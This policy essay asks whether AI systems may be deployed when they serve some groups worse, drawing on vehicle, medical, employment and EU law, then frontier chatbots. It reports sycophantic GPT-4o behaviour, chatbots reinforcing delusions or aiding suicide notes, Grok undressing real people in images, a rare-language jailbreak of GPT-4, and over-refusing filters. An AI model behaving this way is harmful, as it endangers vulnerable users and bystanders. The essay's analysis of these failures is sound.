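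The word "disproportionate" makes Principle 6 weaker than both the promise and the European panel's rule against any increase. How much weaker depends on what the increase is compared with. If cars halved injuries to passengers but raised injuries to cyclists by 5%, one minister could call the increase disproportionate because only cyclists suffered one, while another could call it proportionate because it was small compared with the benefit to passengers. The consultation paper says elsewhere that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group. If that is what the department means, it could delete "disproportionate".

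Principle 6 also does not specify a baseline. If average drivers injure 10 cyclists, careful drivers injure 6 and the automated car injures 8, cyclists face more risk than with careful drivers but less than they do now. The Transport Secretary only has to "have particular regard" to the principles, so a vehicle that falls short on one of them could still be authorised.

The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, and collision records arrive only after the decision to authorise. Officials will instead look at how a vehicle behaves in simulations, on test tracks and on real roads. Testers can stage as many encounters with a dummy in a wheelchair as they need, so this approach may suit small groups better than a target would, but it protects only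 the groups that testers think to include.

Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence named groups that testers might miss. The Department for Transport's summary of the responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), mentions wheelchair users, people with guide dogs, children too short for a car's sensors to recognise easily, and people with darker skin. Of the 59 who answered the question, 85% wanted a principle of equality and fairness. Many said that every group of road users should become safer, not just road users on average. None of the 80 responses came from a disability group, although disabled people are among those with most at stake.

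Several respondents also wanted the government to publish incidents by type of road user, and some wanted it to record victims' protected characteristics, such as race and disability. The consultation paper said only that the comments about data would be considered. The Transport Secretary must report each year on whether the vehicles are meeting the Act's two aims, both about overall safety, and how far their performance is consistent with the principles. Without figures for each group, that report could not show whether Principle 6 was working.

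### What followed the consultation

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), published the next day, the transport technology association ITS UK supported the draft but called for clear definitions, objective measures and practical requirements for evidence. The draft especially needs these for the term "disproportionate".

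MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November. Salisbury (2026) reports in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* that the transport minister, Justin Madders, confirmed that regulators would keep monitoring vehicles once they were on the road. The Institute of the Motor Industry complained that the draft rules set no standard for the technicians who repair and recalibrate the vehicles.

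The principles are still a draft. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), Simon Lightwood, a transport minister, said the government would put the final version to Parliament in 2027. Both Houses must approve it before the Transport Secretary can authorise any vehicle under the Act. CMS expects the whole system to be working in the second half of 2027. Until then, companies can run trials and pilots under other rules.

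British public bodies have a duty under the Equality Act 2010 to consider how their decisions affect people of different races, sexes and ages, among other groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased, because the duty concerns process rather than results.

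### American medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,300 AI-based medical devices by early 2026, according to *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026). Most AI devices reach the market through *510(k) clearance*, which requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This means that it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective.

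This baseline is another device rather than a doctor. Suppose an older program finds 82% of cases in group B, a new one finds 83%, and doctors find 90%. The new program could qualify as equivalent even though patients in B would be worse off with it than with doctors. FDA reviewers can ask for a comparison with doctors, and makers of image-reading software often supply one, but the legal test does not depend on it.

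The FDA addresses differences between groups mainly through nonbinding guidance. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, it recommends that makers test performance by traits such as age, sex, race and ethnicity, and describe the results to users. The FDA has no general limit on how much worse a device may perform for one group. Guidance alone may not achieve much, since few published studies of commercial radiology products report results by subgroup.

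The agency can also approve a device for only some patients, such as adults, and state this on the label. This form of selective deployment depends on doctors following the label, since they may lawfully use the device on patients the label does not cover.

### Section 1557 and the hospital's duty

A different American rule applies to whoever uses the software. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services added a rule, 45 CFR 92.210, on "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers both AI and simple paper checklists. The rule has three parts:

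- A hospital or doctor must not discriminate through the use of such a tool.
- They must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex or another protected trait as an input.
- For each of those tools, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The last two duties took effect in May 2025. They would cover a kidney formula that adjusts its result for race, but they might not cover an AI that reads skin photographs and has no input labelled "race", even if it does badly on dark skin. The general ban still covers that AI, but a hospital has less reason to look for the problem if the second duty does not require it to.

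Luan and colleagues still treated the rule as current law in August 2026. The department's Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule by investigating complaints. It usually negotiates changes, but can ultimately seek to cut off federal money. But in April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unequal effects that nobody intended. Most failures of medical AI are of that kind, so a federal case against a hospital over one is unlikely for now.

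### How liability could change what doctors do

Luan and colleagues built a mathematical model of how such a rule might affect doctors and developers. A developer chooses how accurate to make an AI for each of two groups, and accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group. A doctor then decides whether to consult the AI. If the AI is less accurate for disadvantaged patients, the doctor pays a penalty for following wrong advice about one of them.

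If the fees and costs of using AI are left out, the doctor in this model consults it for a disadvantaged patient when

*ρ* − *λ*(1 − *ρ*) > the doctor's confidence in their own best guess

Here *ρ* is the AI's accuracy for that group, and *λ* is the weight the doctor gives to the penalty relative to the benefit of choosing the right treatment. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time. With no penalty, the doctor consults it whenever they are less than 80% sure. If *λ* is 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 70%. A doctor who is 75% sure then decides alone, so a rule meant to protect the patient lowers their chance of getting the right treatment from 80% to 75%.

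A heavier penalty can reverse this. The developer earns money each time a doctor uses the AI, so it has a reason to improve accuracy for the group doctors have stopped using it for. If *λ* rose to 1 and the developer raised accuracy to 90% in response, the threshold would return to 80%. Luan and colleagues therefore find that as liability increases, doctors' use of the AI for disadvantaged patients first falls and then rises.

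They also find that requiring equal accuracy can harm both groups. The developer may meet the requirement by making the AI much less accurate for the advantaged group and only slightly more accurate for the disadvantaged group, which is close to levelling down. Doctors who earn a fee for using AI may then use it when they would do better without it.

These results come from a model, not from observations of doctors. The model assumes that doctors know how accurate the AI is for each group, which they seldom do, and that they are penalized for each mistake. The actual rule requires reasonable efforts and leaves enforcement largely to an agency. But the model suggests a danger in keeping a rule and hardly enforcing it. Cautious doctors might avoid using the software for patients in the groups the rule names, while developers might feel too little pressure to improve it.

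### Disparate impact

American law also has a general test for unintended discrimination, called *disparate impact*. The Supreme Court established it for employment in 1971, when it ruled that a power company could not demand a high-school diploma that excluded many Black workers and had no proven connection with the job. Congress later wrote the test into the main employment discrimination law, Title VII. A case has three steps:

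1. The worker shows that a particular practice puts people of one race, sex, religion or national origin at a substantial disadvantage.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's needs with less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

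The last step, finding a less discriminatory alternative, suits AI well. Developers can often train several models that are about equally accurate overall but have different gaps between groups, so such an alternative may be easy to find. The law requires employers to adopt it only if it still meets their needs.

The first step in a disparate impact case is usually to compare the share of each group that is selected, not the test's error rates. Federal guidelines treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. If a program passes 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.67, which is below that threshold. But a program could wrongly reject many qualified Black applicants, wrongly pass the same number of unqualified ones, and show no disparity in selection rates.

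The law also compares outcomes between groups, rather than with each group's past outcomes. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims in housing too. Suppose a screening program leads landlords to accept 50% of Black applicants, up from 40%, and 70% of white applicants, up from 50%. Black applicants are better off than before, but the program has widened the disparity and could face a claim that the old system would have avoided.

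The April 2025 order directed agencies to reduce enforcement of disparate impact rules as far as the law allows. That December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own rules under Title VI, which forbids race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. A president cannot repeal Title VII, so workers can still sue, and states such as California enforce their own laws. Patients have less protection because the Supreme Court decided in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, which left enforcement mainly to federal agencies.

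### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates process. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products that need outside approval, such as many medical devices, and AI for listed purposes like hiring, credit scoring and some work by police and courts. Driverless cars are largely exempt from these duties because the EU regulates them under its vehicle-approval rules.

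Developers of high-risk systems must use data that is relevant and "sufficiently representative" of the people the system will be used on. They must look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce those biases. The Act allows them to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they cannot detect or correct bias without it. They must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

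The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. The developer must record how accurate the system is, both overall and for the specific groups it is meant for, and include the group results in the instructions where appropriate. A developer who followed the Act would therefore produce much of the evidence missing from the studies of medical AI, but not a comparison with doctors, which the Act does not require.

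As passed, the Act applied these duties to the listed purposes from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, makers of AI medical devices do not yet have to comply in December 2026.

### One program under five laws

Suppose a company sells a camera program that predicts people's movements. Human observers misjudge 10% of people, whatever their skin colour. The program misjudges 5% of people with light skin and 18% of people with dark skin, but makes fewer errors overall than the observers. A carmaker uses it to predict when pedestrians will step into the road, a hospital uses it to warn nurses that a patient is about to fall, and a warehouse uses it to score job applicants on a lifting test, where the program's errors lower applicants'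 scores.

| Law | Use | Main comparison | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Act and draft principles | Car | Automated cars with careful drivers, and then the risk to each group | The minister could refuse authorisation, since one group's risk rises while others' falls |
| US device clearance | Hospital | The program with an older device | The FDA could clear it if the older device is no better, perhaps with a warning |
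| Section 1557 | Hospital | Treatment of patients by protected trait | The hospital is exposed if it knows of the gap and does nothing, but federal action is unlikely |
| Disparate impact | Warehouse | Pass rates by race | The employer must justify the test, and loses if it refuses a fairer one that works as well |
| EU AI Act | Hospital or warehouse | No fixed comparison | The developer must look for the gap, reduce it and record what remains |

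If human observers misjudged 20% of people with dark skin and the program misjudged 12%, Principle 6 would not rule out using the program, because nobody's risk would have risen. The rejected applicants could still bring a disparate impact claim if their pass rate remained well below that of other applicants. The EU developer would have the same duties as before.

The laws also differ on selective deployment. In Britain, the authorities could limit where the car may drive, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles did in November 2026 when it ordered Waymo off the state's freeways. That would not help pedestrians with dark skin, who may be on any street. The warehouse could not use the program for applicants with light skin and human judges for everyone else, because Title VII forbids employers to treat applicants differently by race, and specifically bars race-based cut-offs and adjustments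 to test scores. The warehouse would have to find a better program or have people judge every applicant.

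## Frontier models: which people do they fail?

A hospital that buys an X-ray program knows what the program is for and who the patients are, but the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) knows much less about its uses and users. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, for anything from tax questions to companionship, and its developer, OpenAI, often cannot tell who is ill, who is a child or who would otherwise have asked a professional. There is also no single human baseline to compare the model with, because without it a user might have turned to a therapist, a friend, a search engine or nobody.

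### People in mental health crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the shares of users who show signs of serious distress. The last column shows how many people those shares would be among a billion users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Per billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.5 million |
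| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.5 million |

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gave lower figures for the first two groups, 560,000 and 1.2 million, because ChatGPT had fewer users then. The shares may also have changed since. Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

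Even a share of 0.1% means a million people a week, but OpenAI counted people who showed signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT failed them. Many were surely distressed before they opened the app, and some were probably not in crisis at all. If a million of a billion users are suicidal, and a detector finds 80% of them but wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the rest, it will flag about 1.3 million people, 38% of them wrongly. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases.

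The share of conversations counted as being about mental health depends even more on the definition. epocrates describes an assessment of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, in which 0.21% involved a real person seeking help for a psychological problem and 4.90% contained any mental health content.

Suppose *N* people are in crisis, the chatbot leaves a share *h* of them worse off than the alternative would have, and it leaves a share *b* better off. Then

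net number made worse off = *N*(*h* − *b*)

If *N* is 1.5 million, *h* is 1% and *b* is 3%, the chatbot harms 15,000 people a week and helps 45,000. If *h* is 3% and *b* is 1%, it harms 45,000 and helps 15,000. OpenAI's figures help estimate *N* but not *h* or *b*, so we can't tell from them whether people in crisis are better or worse off.

### Whether newer models respond better

OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 model met the company's own standard in 92% of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, up from 27% for the previous version. For suicide and self-harm, the figure rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI chose these conversations because models tend to handle them badly, so the remaining 8% or 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about which replies were acceptable.

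Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, published a more independent test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and 157 invented users, many deliberately difficult cases. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model. For some older models, including GPT-4o, the figure was 69% to 82%. The newer models almost never endorsed suicide.

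The remaining failures are less obvious. Transluce found that models still helped with fiction about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves, and occasionally helped with farewell notes. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), a model may urge someone to seek support and supply the harmful material in the same reply. A company that counted only hotline recommendations would record those replies as successes.

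Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, instead used real conversations from 18 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They gave newer models the same conversations up to a chosen message. Every model reinforced delusions less often than the original chatbot had, but each still showed at least one of the harmful behaviours the researchers looked for. One model, GPT-5.4, gave delusional replies more often when it received more of the earlier conversation.

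Some of that improvement may not be real. Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o, and GPT-4o also did much better when the researchers ran it again. They had selected conversations that went badly, and a second attempt at those will usually go better even if the model is no safer. The original chatbot may also have had memories of other conversations, which the test left out. Transluce tested every model on the same invented users, so its comparison does not have the selection problem, and the evidence that newer models are safer is fairly good.

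Neither test included people as a comparison, though a friend might also agree with a delusion or miss a hint about suicide.

### What people in crisis would have done instead

*Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, a survey of American adults, found that 24% used language models for their mental health. These users were more likely to be young, male and Black, and their mental health was poorer. Sentio University's *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support* reports that 48.7% of respondents who used AI and said they had mental health problems turned to chatbots for support. In a March 2026 poll, 30% of Americans without health insurance had asked AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of those with insurance. For some of them, the alternative was probably no professional help.

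A chatbot can also replace help that was available. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her case does not show whether she would otherwise have told nobody, or whether confiding in ChatGPT made her less likely to tell her therapist, who could have acted. Either way, a survey that asks only whether someone has a therapist would get the baseline wrong.

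The best evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. In a trial they published in 2025, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either used it for four weeks or waited. Users' depression symptoms fell by about half, a larger drop than among those who waited. But Therabot was a specialised program, the researchers monitored its conversations, and the trial did not recruit people for psychosis or mania. The trial shows that, for people with common conditions, using a chatbot can be better than waiting. It is still unknown whether a general-purpose model is better than nothing for someone who is losing touch with reality.

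Under the rule that no group may lose, a regulator would have to look at people with psychosis separately, because they could lose even if people in distress gain on average.

### Children and teenagers

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that 67% of children aged 9 to 17 had used AI chatbots. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions, study tools and parental alerts for users aged 13 to 17. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* compares ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts before and after the launch, more than 4,000 in all.

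The new mode still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but it failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have. The testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents, and no parent account received an alert. Only accounts with weeks of such conversations triggered an alert. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even after the testers told the chatbot they were 13.

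OpenAI disputes the result on alerts. *OpenAI首份青少年报告*, a Chinese-language article by 凤凰网 (2026) citing Reuters, quotes a spokesperson saying that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests may have ended by then. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links an account during a crisis could get no warning for hours.

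OpenAI's report on teenagers is more reassuring, but relies heavily on averages. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) adds that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break. Among 10 million teenagers, that could be nearly 200,000, and these may be the teenagers most likely to depend on it. OpenAI also said that almost half of teenagers paused or left within five minutes of a reminder to take a break. Many conversations end within five minutes anyway, so this shows little unless OpenAI reports how many teenagers stop without a reminder.

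Some teenagers benefit from using chatbots. In 2025 the World Bank reported a randomised trial in Edo State, Nigeria, in which secondary-school students practised English with a GPT-4 chatbot after school for six weeks, guided by teachers. Their test scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with students outside the programme, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The other students had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching rather than the chatbot. The trial also provides little evidence about how a chatbot affects a child who uses it alone at night. The same child can gain from one use and be harmed by the other, so "children" is a poor category for judging whether a model does more good than harm.

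### What the lawsuits allege

In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an intense and harmful relationship. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

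The number of cases has since grown. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed over two days in October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when those products encouraged or failed to discourage suicide and violence, fed delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. One of the private cases is over the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs.

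Other cases involve adults. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

These are allegations, and a settlement does not establish that they are true. Even if courts accept every one, the cases will show how serious such failures can be but not how common they are. People whom a chatbot talked out of suicide have no reason to sue, but most people who suffer harm never sue either, and some families may never look at the conversations.

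The courts will not settle whether the chatbots do more good than harm either, because a state can win by showing that OpenAI misled parents about safety, even if most children benefit. Punishing this is reasonable, because a parent who trusts a safeguard that does not work may stop watching for danger.

### Speakers of less common languages and dialects

Models learn mainly from text, and far more text exists in English or Spanish than in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak in West Africa. In August 2025 OpenAI published GPT-5's results on a general-knowledge exam that translators had put into 14 languages. The model answered about 91% of questions correctly in Spanish, 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba, so it made roughly twice as many errors in Yoruba as in Spanish. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

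Safeguards can be weaker in these languages too. In 2023 researchers at Brown University gave GPT-4 harmful requests, which it almost always refused in English. When they translated the requests into several less common languages, 79% of the requests got a harmful answer in at least one of them. The study concerned deliberate misuse, and developers have since trained models in more languages. But if a model fails to recognise dangerous requests in Zulu, it may also miss signs that someone writing in that language is frightened.

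Frontier models leave Yoruba speakers worse off relative to Spanish speakers, but probably no worse off than they would be without the models, because a search engine finds few pages in Yoruba and many users have no expert to ask. The comparison changes if a clinic or government office replaces Yoruba-speaking staff with a model.

Dialect raises a different problem, because the person harmed may not be the one using the model. In *Nature* in 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported that language models matched people who wrote in African American English with less prestigious jobs than people who wrote the same things in standard American English. In hypothetical criminal cases, the models were also more likely to convict them and to sentence them to death. The models' stereotypes were more negative than any that researchers had recorded in people, but the two aren't directly comparable,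 because the human studies had asked about African Americans directly, while the models saw only the dialect. Job applicants screened by a model did not choose it and get none of its convenience, although a human recruiter might also have judged them by how they write.

### Easy questions and repeated failures

Models also fail at tasks that hardly anyone finds difficult. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into sets of four close variants, each set built from a question that at least one model had sometimes got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

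That drop does not mean the failures fall on particular people. Suppose two models are both 97% accurate, but one gets a random 3% of answers wrong and the other always fails on the same 3% of questions. If each question is asked four times, the first model gets all four answers right on about 89% of questions (0.97⁴), and the second does so on 97%. The second model looks more reliable, but if one group asks most of the questions it always fails, most of its failures will fall on that group.

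The kind of question is a better clue to whom the models fail. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual questions than with text. Kelly and colleagues sorted errors by task, not by user, but blind people who ask a model to describe their surroundings would encounter these errors more often than most users. They are also less able to notice them than a sighted person, who can count the mugs. For a blind person, the alternative may be a sighted friend, a volunteer on a video call or no description at all. An imperfect description is often better than none, but it could be worse if the question is whether a road is clear.

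Random errors do not fall evenly either, because some people rely on the model much more often than others. If 99% of conversations are safe and failures are independent, someone who has one conversation has a 1% chance of getting a dangerous reply, while someone who has 100 conversations has a 63% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Developers should therefore report how many users receive a dangerous reply over several months, as well as the share of messages that go wrong.

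## Frontier models: can the release decision be made group by group?

A developer that knew how often its model failed people in crisis would still have to decide whether those failures should stop a release. Few published release rules require that decision. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided whether to release updates to ChatGPT. Automated tests scored a new version on maths, coding and conversation. Experienced staff then held conversations with it, which they called "vibe checks". Safety tests included questions about suicide and health, but the ones that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Finally, a small number of customers tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their ratings and how they used it.

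The most capable models are also tested for catastrophic abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that can improve itself. OpenAI wants to prevent the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that crosses a set threshold in one of these areas needs sufficient safeguards before release. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* worked similarly. None of the three made release depend on how well a model worked for a specific group.

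Developers publish some results by group in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards have included a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes about race, sex or age when a question leaves the answer open. OpenAI's card for GPT-4o compared how well it performed for speakers with different accents. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models, which comes closer to protecting a particular group. But it did not publish a minimum score that a model must reach, or compare the model with the help people would otherwise get. A minimum score would be easy to add, since the test already exists.

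### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. Part of its training involved scoring the model's answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. People tend to reward agreement, and OpenAI believes that adding the ratings, combined with several other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

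The automated tests looked good, and the customers who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. It launched the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

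Breaking the ratings down by group would probably not have helped. People with delusions may enjoy agreement more than other users do, so the people in most danger could have rated the update highest. OpenAI needed to measure harm rather than satisfaction, and it would also have needed a larger trial. At the rate the company later reported, 100,000 users would include only about 150 with explicit signs of suicidal planning.

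OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call". It promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user ratings are good and the only evidence against the model is testers' judgement. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI proposed letting volunteers try some models early, too. That may catch many faults, but people who volunteer to test software are probably not much like people in crisis.

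Withdrawing a model can also hurt a group. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying customers after protests. OpenAI removed GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Some who objected valued its warmth or used it for creative writing, and some regarded it as a friend or partner.

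Whether the objectors had a claim under the rule that no group may lose depends on the baseline. They were worse off than they had been with GPT-4o, but not necessarily worse off than if they had never had a chatbot. The second baseline seems too lenient on a company that encouraged people to rely on its product. Still, keeping GPT-4o for anyone who asked would not have solved the problem. In Transluce's tests, GPT-4o was among the models that most often reinforced delusions, and people whose delusions it reinforced would have been likely to ask for it. The objectors had a better claim to longer notice and help with the change than to keeping the model permanently.

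### Where the four positions strain

Researchers can count an X-ray program's errors. To minimise the total harm from a chatbot, though, a developer would have to weigh better homework against missed signs of suicide risk, and guess what each user would have done without the chatbot. Nobody has a credible estimate of that total, but the developer may not need one for the whole model. If it can turn off a harmful function and leave the rest alone, it only has to compare that function's benefits and harms.

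The same approach makes the rule against group losses more workable, because the rule would forbid almost every release of a whole frontier model but can give a clear answer about a single function. In January 2026, for example, people were using Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make women and girls in photographs appear undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers, which did not protect people whose pictures subscribers edited. It later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

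The women in those pictures were bystanders who gained nothing from the tool, so they had a stronger complaint than a user who gets bad tax advice one day and good advice on others.

Equal performance is hardest to require of general-purpose models. There are about 7,000 languages, and a developer that waited until its model answered factual questions as accurately in Yoruba as in Spanish would deprive Yoruba speakers of something that probably helps them. Requiring equal safeguards would be more reasonable. A company that sells a chatbot in Yoruba could be required to show that the model detects suicidal messages in Yoruba about as well as in Spanish, even if it answers history questions less accurately.

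Speed makes this harder, because one update can reach every user within days. The GPT-4o update took two days. If OpenAI had given it to 1% of users for a week, 5 million people would have had it, including about 7,500 with explicit signs of suicidal planning. That could have been enough to detect a serious problem before the update reached the other 99%, if someone had checked those conversations for harm.

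### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it works, so that anyone can download it. If the model turns out to be harmful, the developer can publish a better one but cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, and no company can monitor or restrict a child's use of it.

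This matters even to someone who cares only about total harm. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of doing 10 units of net good a year and a 20% chance of doing 30 units of net harm. The expected result for the first year is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

If a year of use shows whether the model is beneficial or harmful, a company that runs it on its own computers can withdraw a harmful one. Each later year is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, and ten years are worth 2 + 9 × 8 = 74. Publishing the weights at the start is worth only 2 a year, or 20 over ten years. Publishing them after a year of successful use would keep most of the benefit of both approaches.

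Open weights also have advantages for small groups. Speakers of a less common language can adapt a model themselves when no company finds it profitable. A clinic can run an open model without sending patients' records elsewhere. Users who depend on an open model can keep using it after its developer retires it.

### Age checks, vetted access and limits by topic

A developer that keeps control of its model can deploy it selectively. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Since January 2026 OpenAI has estimated whether a ChatGPT user is a minor from signs such as the account's age and the times of day when the person uses it. Adults mistaken for minors can prove their age.

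The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that OpenAI's system had at one stage mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. Suppose it also mistakes 5% of adults for minors, and that 10% of a million users are minors. Then 12,000 minors get the adult version, and 45,000 adults get the restricted one, where they make up about a third of the users.

How much that matters depends on what the restrictions take away. Having to upload a selfie to get access to erotic roleplay is a small inconvenience for an adult, but being unable to discuss a sexual assault is a more important loss. Proving one's age is also harder for some people than for others. In 2024, the US standards agency NIST tested six programs that estimate age from a face and found that they almost always made larger errors on women than on men. The World Bank estimates that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity.

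Excluding children altogether removes the benefits along with the dangers, and the children may have nowhere better to go. If one company turns a teenager away, they may talk to a parent, or they may download an open model with no safeguards.

Vetted access usually keeps out people who might use a model to harm others, whereas selective deployment in medicine keeps out people whom the system itself might harm. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, to selected organisations and not to the public, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. This protects many people who never use the model, but organisations without access depend on others to find the flaws in their software. A small hospital with old, obscure programs could wait longer than most for fixes and be among the first harmed when attackers get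 similar tools.

Limiting a model by topic can appear to do little harm on average. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that filters designed to block help with dangerous weapons increased refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points. But if biologists sent 1% of requests and received all the extra refusals, the filters would block 38% of their requests. That is an upper limit rather than a likely figure, and a developer could measure the actual rate by testing the filters on biologists' questions.

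Filters can also penalise the way people write. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that models were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. A company that blocks conversations about abuse or self-harm should therefore check whether its filter blocks people asking for help, particularly those who write in a dialect the filter handles badly.

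### The marginal-risk argument

Defenders of a release often argue that only its *marginal risk* counts, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed this approach for open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. OpenAI's framework similarly focuses on "net new" dangers. The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on the most capable models, excludes risks from information already available elsewhere in much the same form.

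The argument is right in principle, because it compares release with what would happen otherwise, as a human baseline does. But an average can hide a large marginal risk to one group. English speakers received fluent scam messages long before language models existed, while a scammer who wanted to target Icelandic speakers had to find someone who could write Icelandic. Suppose a new model leaves the number of successful scams against English speakers at 1,000 a year and raises the number against Icelandic speakers from 2 to 10. The total rises by only 0.8%, but successful scams against Icelandic speakers increase fivefold. A regulator should therefore calculate marginal risk for each group that reasonable testing could identify.

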